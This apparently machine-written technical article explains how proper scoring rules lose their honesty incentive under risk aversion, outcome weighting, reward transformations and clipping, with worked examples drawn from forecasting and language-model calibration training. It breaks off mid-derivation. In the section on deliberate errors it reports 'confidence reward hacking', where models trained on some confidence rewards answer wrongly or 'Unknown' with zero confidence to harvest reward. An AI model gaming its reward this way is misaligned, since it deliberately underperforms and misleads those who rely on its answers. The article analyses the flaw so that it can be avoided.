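# Keeping reported probabilities honest when scores are clipped, transformed or optimised for risk

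## Proper scoring rules and the risk neutrality they assume

A scoring rule is a formula that computes a score from a stated probability and the outcome, for example from a forecaster's 0.7 probability of rain and whether it rained. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where scores summarised how well forecasts performed. Economists now use scoring rules to find out what people believe, and the forecasting tournaments Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use them to evaluate entrants. In the last few years, AI researchers have begun to use them as the reward when training language models to state their confidence in an answer.

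Under a proper scoring rule, a reporter (the person or learning system that states the probability) gets the highest expected score by stating exactly the probability it holds. Honest reporting is therefore best for a reporter that maximises the expected score, but many reporters maximise something else. A person may dislike risk, or an engineer may cap the score, rescale it, or train the system only on its worst cases. The best report can then be far from the reporter's belief, even though the scoring rule is proper.

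### Two scores and why honesty maximises them

Let y be the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The reporter believes that the event has probability q, states a probability r, and receives the score S(r, y), where higher is better. Before the outcome is known, the expected score of the report r is

E(r) = q · S(r, 1) + (1 − q) · S(r, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if r = q gives the highest expected score for every q, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give this definition in general form and trace the word "proper" to a 1968 article by Winkler and Murphy. Much of the recent literature, including Waghmare and Ziegel, treats the score as a penalty to minimise, which changes only the signs.

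Some plausible scoring rules are not proper. One example is one minus the distance between report and outcome, 1 − |y − r|. Its expected value for a reporter with belief q is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r), which is linear in r and increases with r whenever q is above one half. A reporter with a belief of 0.7 expects a score of 0.58 if it reports 0.7 and 0.70 if it reports 1, so it maximises its expected score by reporting 1. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a published reward for language models, based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not proper either.

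Squaring the distance repairs the fault. The quadratic score, or Brier score after the meteorologist who introduced it in 1950, is

S(r, y) = 1 − (y − r)².

Its expected value is 1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r², which rearranges to

E(r) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Only the last term contains the report r. It is zero when r equals the belief q and negative otherwise, so the score is strictly proper. A misreport lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from q.

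The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to what happened: ln r if the event occurs and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Its expected value is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), with slope

q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r) = (q − r) / (r(1 − r)).

The slope is positive when r is below q and negative when r is above q, so the only maximum is again at r = q.

For a belief of 0.7 the numbers are as follows.

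| Report r | Quadratic, event happens | Quadratic, it does not | Quadratic, expected | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not | Logarithmic, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

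The quadratic score gives the same penalty for an error of 0.2 in either direction. The logarithmic score penalises the overconfident error more and has no lower limit, which is why people often clip it.

Both derivations follow the same pattern. When the event happens, the score rises with the report r at a rate k(r)(1 − r); when it does not, the score falls at a rate k(r)r. The factor k(r) is 2 for the quadratic score and 1/(r(1 − r)) for the logarithmic one. The slope of the expected score is therefore k(r)(q − r), and any positive k gives a strictly proper rule. Tan and colleagues include this slope condition in a theorem on confidence rewards. One can also use it to check a home-made score quickly, by dividing the score's derivative by 1 − r for when the event happens and by −r for when it does not, then seeing whether the two results agree and are positive.

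### What risk neutrality means

A reporter is risk neutral if it cares only about the expected amount of score, money or reward. Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function u, which gives the value of each payoff to the person who receives it. A straight line represents risk neutrality. A concave curve, on which each further unit adds less value than the last, represents risk aversion, and a convex curve represents risk seeking. Bickel (2007) observes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that maximising the expected score "implicitly assumes the utility function is linear".

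The table shows why the assumption of risk neutrality matters. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it scores either 0.91 or 0.51. Reporting 0.5 instead guarantees 0.75 and lowers the expected score by only 0.04. Reporting 0.65 lowers it by just 0.0025 and narrows the gap between the two possible scores from 0.40 to 0.30. Because the expected score is nearly flat around the honest report, even mild risk aversion is enough to move the forecaster away from it. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which subjects were significantly risk averse even over small gambles, and they urge caution about experimental data collected with scoring rules.

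A learning system's training objective determines how it treats risk, as a utility function does for a person. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates several responses to a question, here each with an answer and a stated confidence. The algorithm subtracts the average reward from the reward of each response, then makes responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable, in proportion to the difference. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe this standard method as risk neutral because it maximises the mean reward.

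Suppose a model is right on 70% of a class of questions it cannot tell apart, and sometimes reports 0.7 confidence and sometimes 0.9. With the quadratic score as reward, 0.9 earns 0.08 more than 0.7 when the answer is right and 0.32 less when it is wrong. On average, 0.9 earns 0.04 less per question (0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04), so training gradually makes it rarer. If the algorithm used only which report scored higher, and not by how much, 0.9 would win seven times out of ten and training would push the confidence up.

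In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model with a reward of one point for a correct answer minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages of text, a model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37, meaning that its stated confidence and its actual accuracy differed by 37 percentage points on average. Adding the scoring rule to the reward reduced the error to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). Training with a proper score can therefore produce well-calibrated confidence, at least on questions like those in the training set. On other datasets the error was still 0.21.

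### Changes that do no harm

Two alterations leave the best report of a risk-neutral reporter where it was. One can multiply the score by a positive constant a, and one can add any term b(y) that depends on the outcome and not on the report. The expected score becomes

a · E(r) + q · b(1) + (1 − q) · b(0),

and since r appears only in E(r), the maximum stays at r = q. Waghmare and Ziegel call such changes "inconsequential" and treat the resulting scores as equivalent. A paymaster may therefore convert points into dollars at a fixed rate, add a show-up fee, or pay a bonus whenever the event occurs.

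This permission assumes that the reporter is risk neutral and cannot influence the outcome. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that a larger stake or a higher base payment will in general change a risk-averse reporter's report. A language model that chooses its own answer can also influence the outcome. If its answer is correct with probability q, an honest model expects a quadratic score of 1 − q(1 − q), which equals 1 at both q = 0 and q = 1. A model could therefore collect the full score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and declaring zero confidence in it.

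The reward of Damani and colleagues adds a point for correctness, which removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The point depends only on the outcome, so it does not change which confidence is best to report. It raises the expected total for an honest report to 1 + q² (or q² without the constant), which grows with q, the chance of being right. Adding the same point to the logarithmic score is not enough. The expected total for an honest report is then q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is negative for q between zero and about 0.65, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly zero. Damani and colleagues therefore restrict their guarantee to bounded scores. Tan and colleagues call this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and found it in training on practical datasets.

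### Weighting one outcome more than the other

Most of the damage to proper scores comes from a multiplier that differs between outcomes. Suppose that the score under outcome y passes through a positive weight w(y) before it reaches the reporter. Writing q(1) = q and q(0) = 1 − q, the reporter now maximises

q(1) · w(1) · S(r, 1) + q(0) · w(0) · S(r, 0).

Divide this by the constant q(1)w(1) + q(0)w(0), which does not move the maximum. The two coefficients now sum to one, so the expression is the ordinary expected score of a reporter whose belief is proportional to w(y)q(y). The scoring rule is proper, and such a reporter would state its belief. Hence the best report is

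r = w(1)q / (w(1)q + w(0)(1 − q)).

Equivalently, the reported odds equal the believed odds multiplied by w(1)/w(0). The derivation requires only that the score be strictly proper, so the rule holds for both the quadratic and the logarithmic score.

Suppose a reporter believes an event has probability 0.6, and points are weighted by 1 if it happens and by 2 if it does not. The best report is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43, so the reporter does best to call the event unlikely despite thinking it more likely than not. Under the quadratic score, that report earns an expected 1.057 weighted points, compared with 1.016 for an honest report.

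Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, state the rule for continuous quantities and credit it to Gneiting and Ranjan. They are concerned that forecasters are often judged only after a disaster, which gives every uneventful day a weight of zero. For a yes-or-no event, the rule then gives r = 1 for any belief above zero, so the forecaster does best by always predicting disaster with certainty. They simulated the continuous version with a forecaster who made the best use of the available information and an "extremist" whose forecasts were deliberately far too high. Over all cases, the logarithmic penalty was 1.22 for the good forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's penalty was lower, at 1.88 compared with 2.30 for the good forecaster.

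Dividing a score by a quantity that depends on the outcome also weights the outcomes differently. Atmospheric scientists often use a skill score, which divides the forecaster's improvement on a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. For a single forecast under the quadratic score, with a reference probability of 0.1, the divisor is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. The weights are the reciprocals, about 1.23 and 100, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 maximises the expected skill score by reporting 0.005. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They also cite Murphy's 1973 result that, for the quadratic score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate. The danger is therefore greatest when the divisor is calculated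 from few cases.

When the weights depend on the report r as well as on the outcome, the formula becomes an equation to solve for r, with the weights evaluated at r. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller obtain such an equation for curved utilities, where the weight is the slope of the utility function at the payoff received.

### The order of work

Anyone who sets up or inspects a scoring scheme should begin by writing down what the reporter maximises, including everything that happens between the score and the reward. For people, this depends on more than the payment rule. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) shows that an expert's other stakes in the event can also affect the stated probability. For a learning system, it depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025)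 shows that when rewards are simply right or wrong, the basic algorithm REINFORCE maximises the probability t of a correct answer, while the popular algorithm GRPO maximises something close to arcsin(√t).

Once the objective is written out, one can compute the best report r for a range of beliefs q and see where the two differ. If an outcome weight causes the difference, the cleanest fix is to remove it. Where that is impossible but the weights are known and positive, one can recover the belief by multiplying the reported odds by w(0)/w(1). In the example above, the report of 0.43 has odds of 0.75, and doubling them gives 1.5, the odds of 0.6. No correction can recover the belief where the scheme maps different beliefs to the same report, as it does when one weight is zero.

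The last step is to test the reporter on events whose probabilities are known, such as draws from an urn with 60 red balls in 100. If the reporter knows the contents of the urn and still reports 0.43 for red, it is responding to something missing from the written objective.

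## What a curved utility or reward transformation does to the report

Suppose that a reporter values a score S at u(S), where u is smooth and increasing. For a person, u is the utility of money. For a learning system, it is any smooth function that an engineer applies to the score before training. The reporter now chooses r to maximise

q · u(S(r, 1)) + (1 − q) · u(S(r, 0)).

When the report changes a little, the curve multiplies the resulting change in score by u′, the slope of u at the score received. The two slopes therefore act as outcome weights evaluated at the report itself, and the rule for weighted outcomes gives the odds condition

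r/(1 − r) = [q/(1 − q)] × [u′(S(r, 1)) / u′(S(r, 0))].

If u is a straight line, the ratio of slopes is 1 and the report is honest.

When a score treats the two outcomes alike, as the quadratic and logarithmic scores do, a report above 0.5 scores higher if the event happens. A concave u is flatter at the higher score, so the ratio of its slope there to its slope at the lower score is below 1. This moves the report for a belief above 0.5 down towards 0.5. The report stays above 0.5, because at 0.5 the two scores are equal and the ratio is 1. A convex u is steeper at the higher score, so it moves the report up towards 1. For a belief below 0.5, a concave u moves the report up towards 0.5 and a convex u moves it down towards 0.

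The condition also implies that if the slope of u varies by at most a factor K over the range of possible scores, the reported odds stay within a factor K of the believed odds. If the slope varies by at most 10%, a belief of 0.7 cannot lead to a report below about 0.68.

### The quadratic score under a square-root utility

Let a person value a payment x at √x, and pay them the quadratic score in some unit of money. The slope of the utility is 1/(2√x), so for a belief of 0.9 the condition reads

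r/(1 − r) = 9 × √[(1 − r²) / (r(2 − r))].

The numerical solution is r ≈ 0.834. An honest report would have scored 0.99 or 0.19, depending on the outcome, while the shaded one scores 0.97 or 0.30. The person gives up 0.004 of expected score to raise the score in the bad outcome by 0.11. A belief of 0.7 leads to a report of 0.65.

### The logarithmic score under an exponential utility

Exponential utility has a slope proportional to e^(−λx), where λ measures risk aversion. A positive λ gives a concave curve and a negative λ a convex one. Under the logarithmic score, the slope is proportional to r^(−λ) if the event happens and to (1 − r)^(−λ) if it does not, so the ratio of slopes is the reported odds raised to the power −λ. Collecting the reported odds on one side gives

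reported odds = (believed odds)^(1/(1 + λ)), for λ above −1.

| λ | Report for a belief of 0.6 | for 0.9 | for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.985 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.988 | 0.9999 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula does not cover the last row, λ = −1. The utility there is e^S, and since S is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the reward is that probability. This is the improper linear score, so any belief above one half leads to a report of 1. If an engineer drops the logarithm because the raw probability is bounded, and rewards a model with the probability it gave to the true outcome, they have made this change.

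With the quadratic score, convex exponential utility fails in a different way. The condition becomes

ln(believed odds) = ln(reported odds) + λ(2r − 1).

Optimal reports never quite reach 0 or 1, but when λ is below −2, none fall within an interval around 0.5. At λ = −4, a reporter with a belief of 0.51 does best to report about 0.98. The optimal report still satisfies the odds condition, but for beliefs near one half the condition has several solutions, and some are not maxima. With a convex transformation, it is therefore safer to compute the whole expected-utility curve than to rely on solving the equation.

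In reinforcement learning, maximising exponential utility goes by the name of the entropic objective:

−(1/λ) · ln E[e^(−λZ)],

where Z is the reward. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, call this quantity the entropic certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the agent values as much as the random one. It approaches the average reward as λ goes to zero and the worst possible reward as λ grows without limit. The logarithm on the outside makes no difference to the ranking of reports, so the power formula and the table apply unchanged.

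Exponential utility is appealing partly for mathematical reasons. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) derives Bellman equations for it, which relate the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. Much of reinforcement learning relies on such equations. Liu and Saona note that exponential utility is also the only strictly risk-averse expected utility under which adding a fixed sum to every payoff leaves all choices between gambles unchanged.

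That convenience is a drawback for forecasting, because neither a base payment nor a large number of questions reduces the distortion. If the events are independent and the reporter receives the total score, the expectation of e^(−λ × total) is the product of one factor per question, so the reporter distorts each answer as much as if it were the only one. A smaller stake does reduce the distortion. With b units of money per point and a risk aversion of α per unit of money, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that the exponent is 1/(1 + αb), so λ is the product αb. Cutting the payment to a tenth moves a reporter from the first row of the table to the second. Likewise, multiplying a learning system's reward by ten while keeping λ fixed makes the objective ten times as risk averse.

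### How general the pattern is, and how large

According to Bickel's summary of a 1970 article by Winkler and Murphy, under the quadratic score with quadratic and exponential utilities, risk-averse assessors hedge towards the uniform distribution and risk-seeking ones move towards 0 or 1. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove the result for risk-averse assessors for any strictly concave utility and any smooth, strictly proper score that treats the outcomes alike. They also show that a reporter who is more risk averse at every level of wealth hedges more.

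The effect of changing the stakes or adding a base payment depends on the shape of the utility curve. Square-root utility has constant relative risk aversion, so doubling all payments does not change the report. But its absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, so a base payment brings the report closer to the belief. If the person in the square-root example also receives a fixed fee of ten times the maximum score, the report for a belief of 0.9 rises from 0.834 to 0.897. Under exponential utility, the fee would not change the report. Someone who sets the payments without knowing the curve therefore cannot be sure that either change will help.

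Bickel finds that risk aversion shifts reports only slightly when the stakes are small relative to the assessor's risk tolerance. He rescales the scores so that certainty in the right answer earns 1 and a uniform report earns 0, and gives the assessor an exponential utility with risk tolerance R, the reciprocal of its risk aversion. With R = 10, no report in his examples with two or four possible answers moves by more than 0.04. With R = 1, where the stakes are about as large as the risk tolerance, the shift reaches roughly 0.20. The logarithmic score usually distorts reports least, even though its losses are unlimited. For a belief of 0.9 and R = 1, the odds condition gives a report of 0.71 under his logarithmic score and 0.68 under his quadratic one. He also cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a quadratic utility causes a larger shift, from a belief of 0.9 to a report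 of 0.64.

Under the logarithmic score with λ = 1, the reporter takes the square root of each belief and rescales the results to sum to one. This shrinks the ratio between any two probabilities, but when a question has more than two answers, it can also move a probability past the uniform value. In an example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, beliefs of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 become reports of 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51, so the 0.30 rises past one third.

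This compression can mislead whoever acts on the reports. For example, a firm might earn the same profit from a project whether it succeeds fully or partially, and nothing if it fails. The forecaster believes project A's three outcomes are equally likely and reports this, because the square-root rule leaves equal beliefs unchanged. For project B, the forecaster believes the probabilities are 0.68 for full success, 0 for partial success and 0.32 for failure, which the rule turns into reports of 0.59, 0 and 0.41. The firm sees a 33% risk of failure for A and 41% for B, so it chooses A, although the forecaster believes B is less likely to fail. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that such a reversal exists for every strictly risk-averse forecaster under the standard scores. They describe it as a violation of first-order stochastic dominance, because the firm prefers a gamble that is worse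 under the forecaster's beliefs, whatever the firm's attitude to risk. This cannot happen with only two outcomes, because a higher belief then always leads to a higher report.

The wording of the question matters for the same reason. A forecaster who thinks three results, including failure, are equally likely reports one third for failure when asked about all three, but 0.41 when asked only whether the project will fail.

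All of this assumes that the reporter maximises expected utility. In 2019, Chambers, Healy and Lambert characterised the reports that proper scores induce under broader preferences. Liu and Saona note that these preferences may combine risk aversion with ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose probabilities are uncertain.

### Smooth transformations in machine learning

Machine-learning engineers often compress rewards or value estimates, because a neural network learns poorly when its targets range from 1 to 10,000. Few of them had probability reports in mind, but the odds condition shows what each transformation would do to one. Three are common enough to work through:

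- The signed square root is sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.
- The symmetric logarithm, or symlog, is sign(z) ln(|z| + 1).
- The log-sigmoid is −ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the reward minus a reference value.

If the algorithm maximises the average transformed score and the log-sigmoid's reference value is zero, the best reports for a belief of 0.9 are as follows.

| Transformation | Quadratic score, 1 − (y − r)² | Quadratic score, −(y − r)² | Logarithmic score |
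|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Signed square root | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Symlog | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The two quadratic columns differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect what a risk-neutral reporter reports. Under the signed square root and symlog, however, it reverses the direction of the error. Both transformations compress large numbers of either sign, so they are concave for gains and convex for losses. A score that runs from 0 to 1 therefore makes the system underconfident, while the same score written as a penalty makes it overconfident. The logarithmic score is never positive, so it always falls in their convex region. The log-sigmoid is concave everywhere and pulls every report towards 0.5.

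Of the three, the log-sigmoid is the one researchers have applied to a language model's reward. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) take a reward model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer and pass its output through the log-sigmoid. The resulting reward is nearly linear below a reference response and flattens quickly above it. In their example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With the raw reward, training favours the better response by a factor of about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01, which reduces the incentive to exploit errors in the reward model. This is sensible when the reward measures helpfulness, but applying the same function to a calibration score would remove part of the incentive for well-founded confidence. Wang and colleagues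 tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. There is no public documentation of how many deployed systems use it.

The signed square root was introduced to replace hard clipping, which makes a single pin in the video game Bowling worth as much as a strike. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) left the rewards unchanged and compressed the system's estimates of each action's value. *Agent57* (2020), which describes an agent for Atari games, compresses action values in the same way.

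When outcomes are uncertain, compressing value estimates is not necessarily safer than compressing rewards. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if the function is linear or the environment is deterministic. Neither condition holds when a curved function is used in a forecasting task. Their update transforms each observed return and then averages, so if the environment scores a report immediately, the report's learned value is the average of its transformed score. An agent that picks the report with the highest value then behaves as if the engineer had transformed the reward, and the table applies. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) describes an agent that becomes risk averse under such an update and prefers a certain value to an uncertain one with a higher expectation.

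Whether a curved transformation distorts the report depends on whether it is applied before or after averaging. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that averaging random targets in logarithmic units underestimates their value, so it averages them in ordinary units before taking the logarithm. Compressing the average leaves the ranking of reports unchanged, so the distortion disappears.

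DreamerV3, a system that learns by predicting how its environment will behave, uses plain symlog for observations but a separate method for rewards and returns, because these may be random (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). The network assigns probabilities to a grid of possible values, and training splits each observed value between the two nearest grid points. Averaging the grid in ordinary units then recovers the mean. Averaging in symlog units and converting afterwards would reintroduce the distortion. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025), which presents a more recent world model, also uses symlog and the two-point encoding to predict both rewards and values.

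Checking a training system means finding out where it averages over outcomes and whether it applies a curved function before that. A value estimate used only as a baseline, subtracted equally from the reward of every possible report, cannot change which report is best, however much it is compressed.

### Paying the inverse utility

When the reporter's utility function u is known, the payer can cancel its effect by paying u⁻¹(S) instead of the score S. The utility of that payment is S, so the reporter's expected utility equals the expected score, and honest reporting again maximises it. This requires that u can take every value the score can take. Bickel credits the idea to a 1969 article by Winkler, as does Carvalho (2015) in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*.

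For square-root utility, the paymaster squares the quadratic score. An honest report of 0.9 then earns 0.98 or 0.04 where it used to earn 0.99 or 0.19. For exponential utility with λ = 1, one suitable payment is

−ln[0.368 + 0.632(y − r)²],

which runs from 0 for a confident error to 1 for a confident success and pays 0.98 or 0.13 for a report of 0.9. Liu and Saona prove that every proper rule for an exponential reporter has this structure: e^(−λ × payment) must itself be a proper penalty for a risk-neutral one. The remedy can even make an improper score honest. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of the payment will tell the truth if paid the linear score, since the logarithm of the stated probability is the logarithmic score.

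The correction is accurate only if the assumed utility curve is accurate. Suppose the paymaster squares the quadratic score for someone who is actually risk neutral. With u(S) = S², the odds condition gives a best report of 3q − 1 for beliefs between one third and two thirds, and 0 or 1 outside that range. A belief of 0.6 leads to a report of 0.8, and a belief of 0.7 leads to a report of 1. These errors are far larger than the shading the correction was meant to remove. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller warn that measurements of individual risk aversion are noisy and that even a person's current mood can change their risk aversion.

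No single rule with non-random payments can elicit an exact probability unless the reporter's utility curve is known. Liu and Saona show this for reporters with exponential utility by considering extreme risk aversion, where only the lower of a report's two possible payments matters. For honesty to be optimal at every belief, all reports strictly between 0 and 1 must have the same lower payment. Two reports that pay this amount under the same outcome must also pay the same under the other outcome, or everyone would choose the more generous one. That leaves at most two different bets, one on the event and one against it, which must offer equal prizes. Such a rule reveals only which outcome the reporter thinks is more likely. Getting an exact probability from someone whose attitude to risk is unknown therefore requires either measuring that attitude or making the payment a lottery.

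Knowing a person's utility curve exactly may not be enough to get an honest report. Many psychologists and economists hold that people also distort probabilities when they choose between gambles, typically giving too much weight to small chances and too little to moderate and large ones. In rank-dependent utility theory, a person who believes the better payment has chance p gives it a decision weight W(p) when choosing. Carvalho proves that such a person, if paid the inverse utility of a proper score, reports W(p) instead of p. This happens because the person's utility from the payment equals the score, so they maximise the expected score with W(p) in place of p.

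Carvalho uses a standard weighting function, with parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, to calculate that a belief of 0.8 leads to a report of 0.607 if all payments are gains and 0.743 if all are losses. Although the curvature correction is exact in both cases, changing the base payment so that gains become losses moves the report by about 14 percentage points.

If W is known, one can also undo this distortion by finding the probability whose weight equals the report. Carvalho proposes measuring W by asking the person about events with known probabilities, such as the toss of a biased coin, and adding a bonus large enough that one outcome always pays more than the other. Without the bonus, the outcome the person reports as more likely always pays more, so the measurement covers only half of the curve. The correction still depends on the assumed theory of choice. Under a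 rival model that Carvalho also works through, the same belief of 0.8 leads to a report of 0.569, and inverting that report with the rank-dependent curve would give the wrong belief.

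## Clipping scores and clamping reports

Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit itself. Plotted against the original score, the reward is a straight line within the limit and flat beyond it. This curve is convex for a score floor and concave for a score cap. As the results for curved utilities suggest, a floor pushes reports towards 0 and 1, and a cap pushes them towards the middle. But the curve has a sharp corner, so reports jump or pile up where a smooth curve would only shift them. Programmers also use "clipping" to mean limiting the report before scoring it. That separate operation, called a report clamp here, is almost harmless.

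### Why designers bound a score

Under the logarithmic score, a reporter who gives a probability of 0.999 to an event that doesn't happen scores −6.9, and one who gives it a probability of 1 scores minus infinity. A single infinite reward ruins a training run. A very large finite one can outweigh all the others in its batch, because the size of each update depends on how far a reward lies from the average.

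*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a model that may decline to answer. The user writes a required accuracy t into the prompt. The model scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than declining exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 9 for 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. One set of parameters serves every target, so questions with high targets can dominate the updates. The number of these questions varies from batch to batch, which makes training erratic.

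Reward clipping became common through video games. DeepMind tested its DQN agent on seven Atari games in 2013 and on 49 in 2015. Points in these games range from single digits to thousands, and DQN's designers wanted one learning rate for all of them, so they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. The agent could then no longer tell a large reward from a small one, which is why Pohlen and colleagues compressed values instead. The lost distinction matters little in many games, because an agent that collects many small rewards also gets a high score.

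Keeping only the sign of a probability score removes the incentive to report honestly, because only the size of the reward distinguishes a good report from a bad one. With the quadratic score 1 − (y − r)², every report r strictly between 0 and 1 then earns one point whatever the outcome y. With the logarithmic score, the sign is −1 for every report except a certain and correct one, so the reporter does best to claim certainty in the likelier outcome.

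### When a deliberate error pays

Designers have another reason to prefer bounded scores when a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Unless the bonus for correct answers is large enough, a deliberate error with zero confidence can pay better than an honest attempt. Damani and colleagues prove how large this bonus, λ, must be. With S as the confidence score, an honest model whose answer is right with probability q expects a total of

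W(q) = λq + q · S(q, 1) + (1 − q) · S(q, 0).

Suppose that the model improves its answer slightly, so that q rises. The correct outcome becomes more likely and the honest report moves up with q. The movement of the report has no first-order effect, because the report was already at its best value. That leaves

W′(q) = λ + S(q, 1) − S(q, 0).

A better answer never lowers the expected total if the bonus λ is at least S(q, 0) − S(q, 1) for every q. When the score treats the two outcomes alike, this gap is largest at zero confidence, where a wrong answer gets the best possible score and a correct one gets the worst, so the bonus must be at least as large as the full range of the score. A bonus of one point is just enough for the quadratic score, which has a range of 1, but no finite bonus is enough for the logarithmic score, because its range is infinite.

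Multiplying the score by a constant is therefore risky once there is a bonus, although it is harmless when the model only reports a probability. If the quadratic score has weight k and the bonus is one point, the honest total (dropping the additive constant) is q − kq(1 − q). For k = 2 this is negative whenever q is below one half, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores 0. An engineer can double the weight by accident, because a common definition of the Brier score sums the squared error over both outcomes, which gives 2(y − r)².

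Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a three-billion-parameter language model, with several such rewards. Each reward in the table includes one point for a correct answer. HotpotQA-Modified is a version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed at random from each question, and DeepMath-103K is a set of mathematics problems.

| Confidence score and its weight | Chance of being right below which a deliberate error pays | Accuracy, HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Accuracy, HotpotQA-Modified, hard | Accuracy, DeepMath-103K, easy |
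|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Quadratic, 1 | never | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Quadratic, 2 | 0.50 | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Logarithmic, 1 | 0.65 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Logarithmic, 0.19 | 0.013 | 63% | 21% | 53% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the quadratic score reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect from a model that gives up selectively. On DeepMath-103K, the model gave up altogether, and by the end of a run it might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward barely reduced accuracy on BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, so models do not always learn to earn the reward by giving up. Tan and colleagues do not establish when they do.

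They also give a more precise condition than boundedness. In their notation, a correct answer with confidence r earns f(r) and a wrong one earns g(r). Their "non-hackable" schemes must satisfy the slope condition for a proper score, and a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. This is enough because W′ equals f − g, which only grows as confidence rises. The condition allows the bonus to depend on the stated confidence.

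One scheme that passes awards r for a correct answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. Its penalty for confident errors is unlimited, but a model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose. The plain logarithmic score has that loophole because its penalty for hesitant correct answers is unlimited. Unlimited penalties for confident errors may still cause trouble in training. Accuracy on easy DeepMath-103K questions was only 33% under this scheme, and the incentives don't explain the drop.

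### A floor makes certainty too cheap

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that setting a minimum value for the logarithmic score, the obvious repair, makes it improper. They trained a language model to search the news and forecast events, mainly using the quadratic score, but also considered a logarithmic score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001.

Suppose a forecaster believes an outcome has probability 0.9995 and its alternative 0.0005. If the alternative occurs, the honest report and a report of 1 both score the floor, ln 0.001. If the favoured outcome occurs, a report of 1 scores 0, slightly more than the honest report's ln 0.9995. Reporting 1 is never worse and sometimes better, so the forecaster should claim certainty.

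This counterexample covers beliefs closer to certainty than the floor probability, but the damage extends further. Let ε be the floor probability, so that the floor is ln ε, and take a belief above one half. Write d = 1 − q for the reporter's doubt. If d is at least ε, the honest report does not touch the floor and earns −H(d) on average, where

H(d) = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d).

A report of 1 earns 0 with probability 1 − d and ln ε with probability d. It beats the honest report when

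d · ln(1/ε) < H(d).

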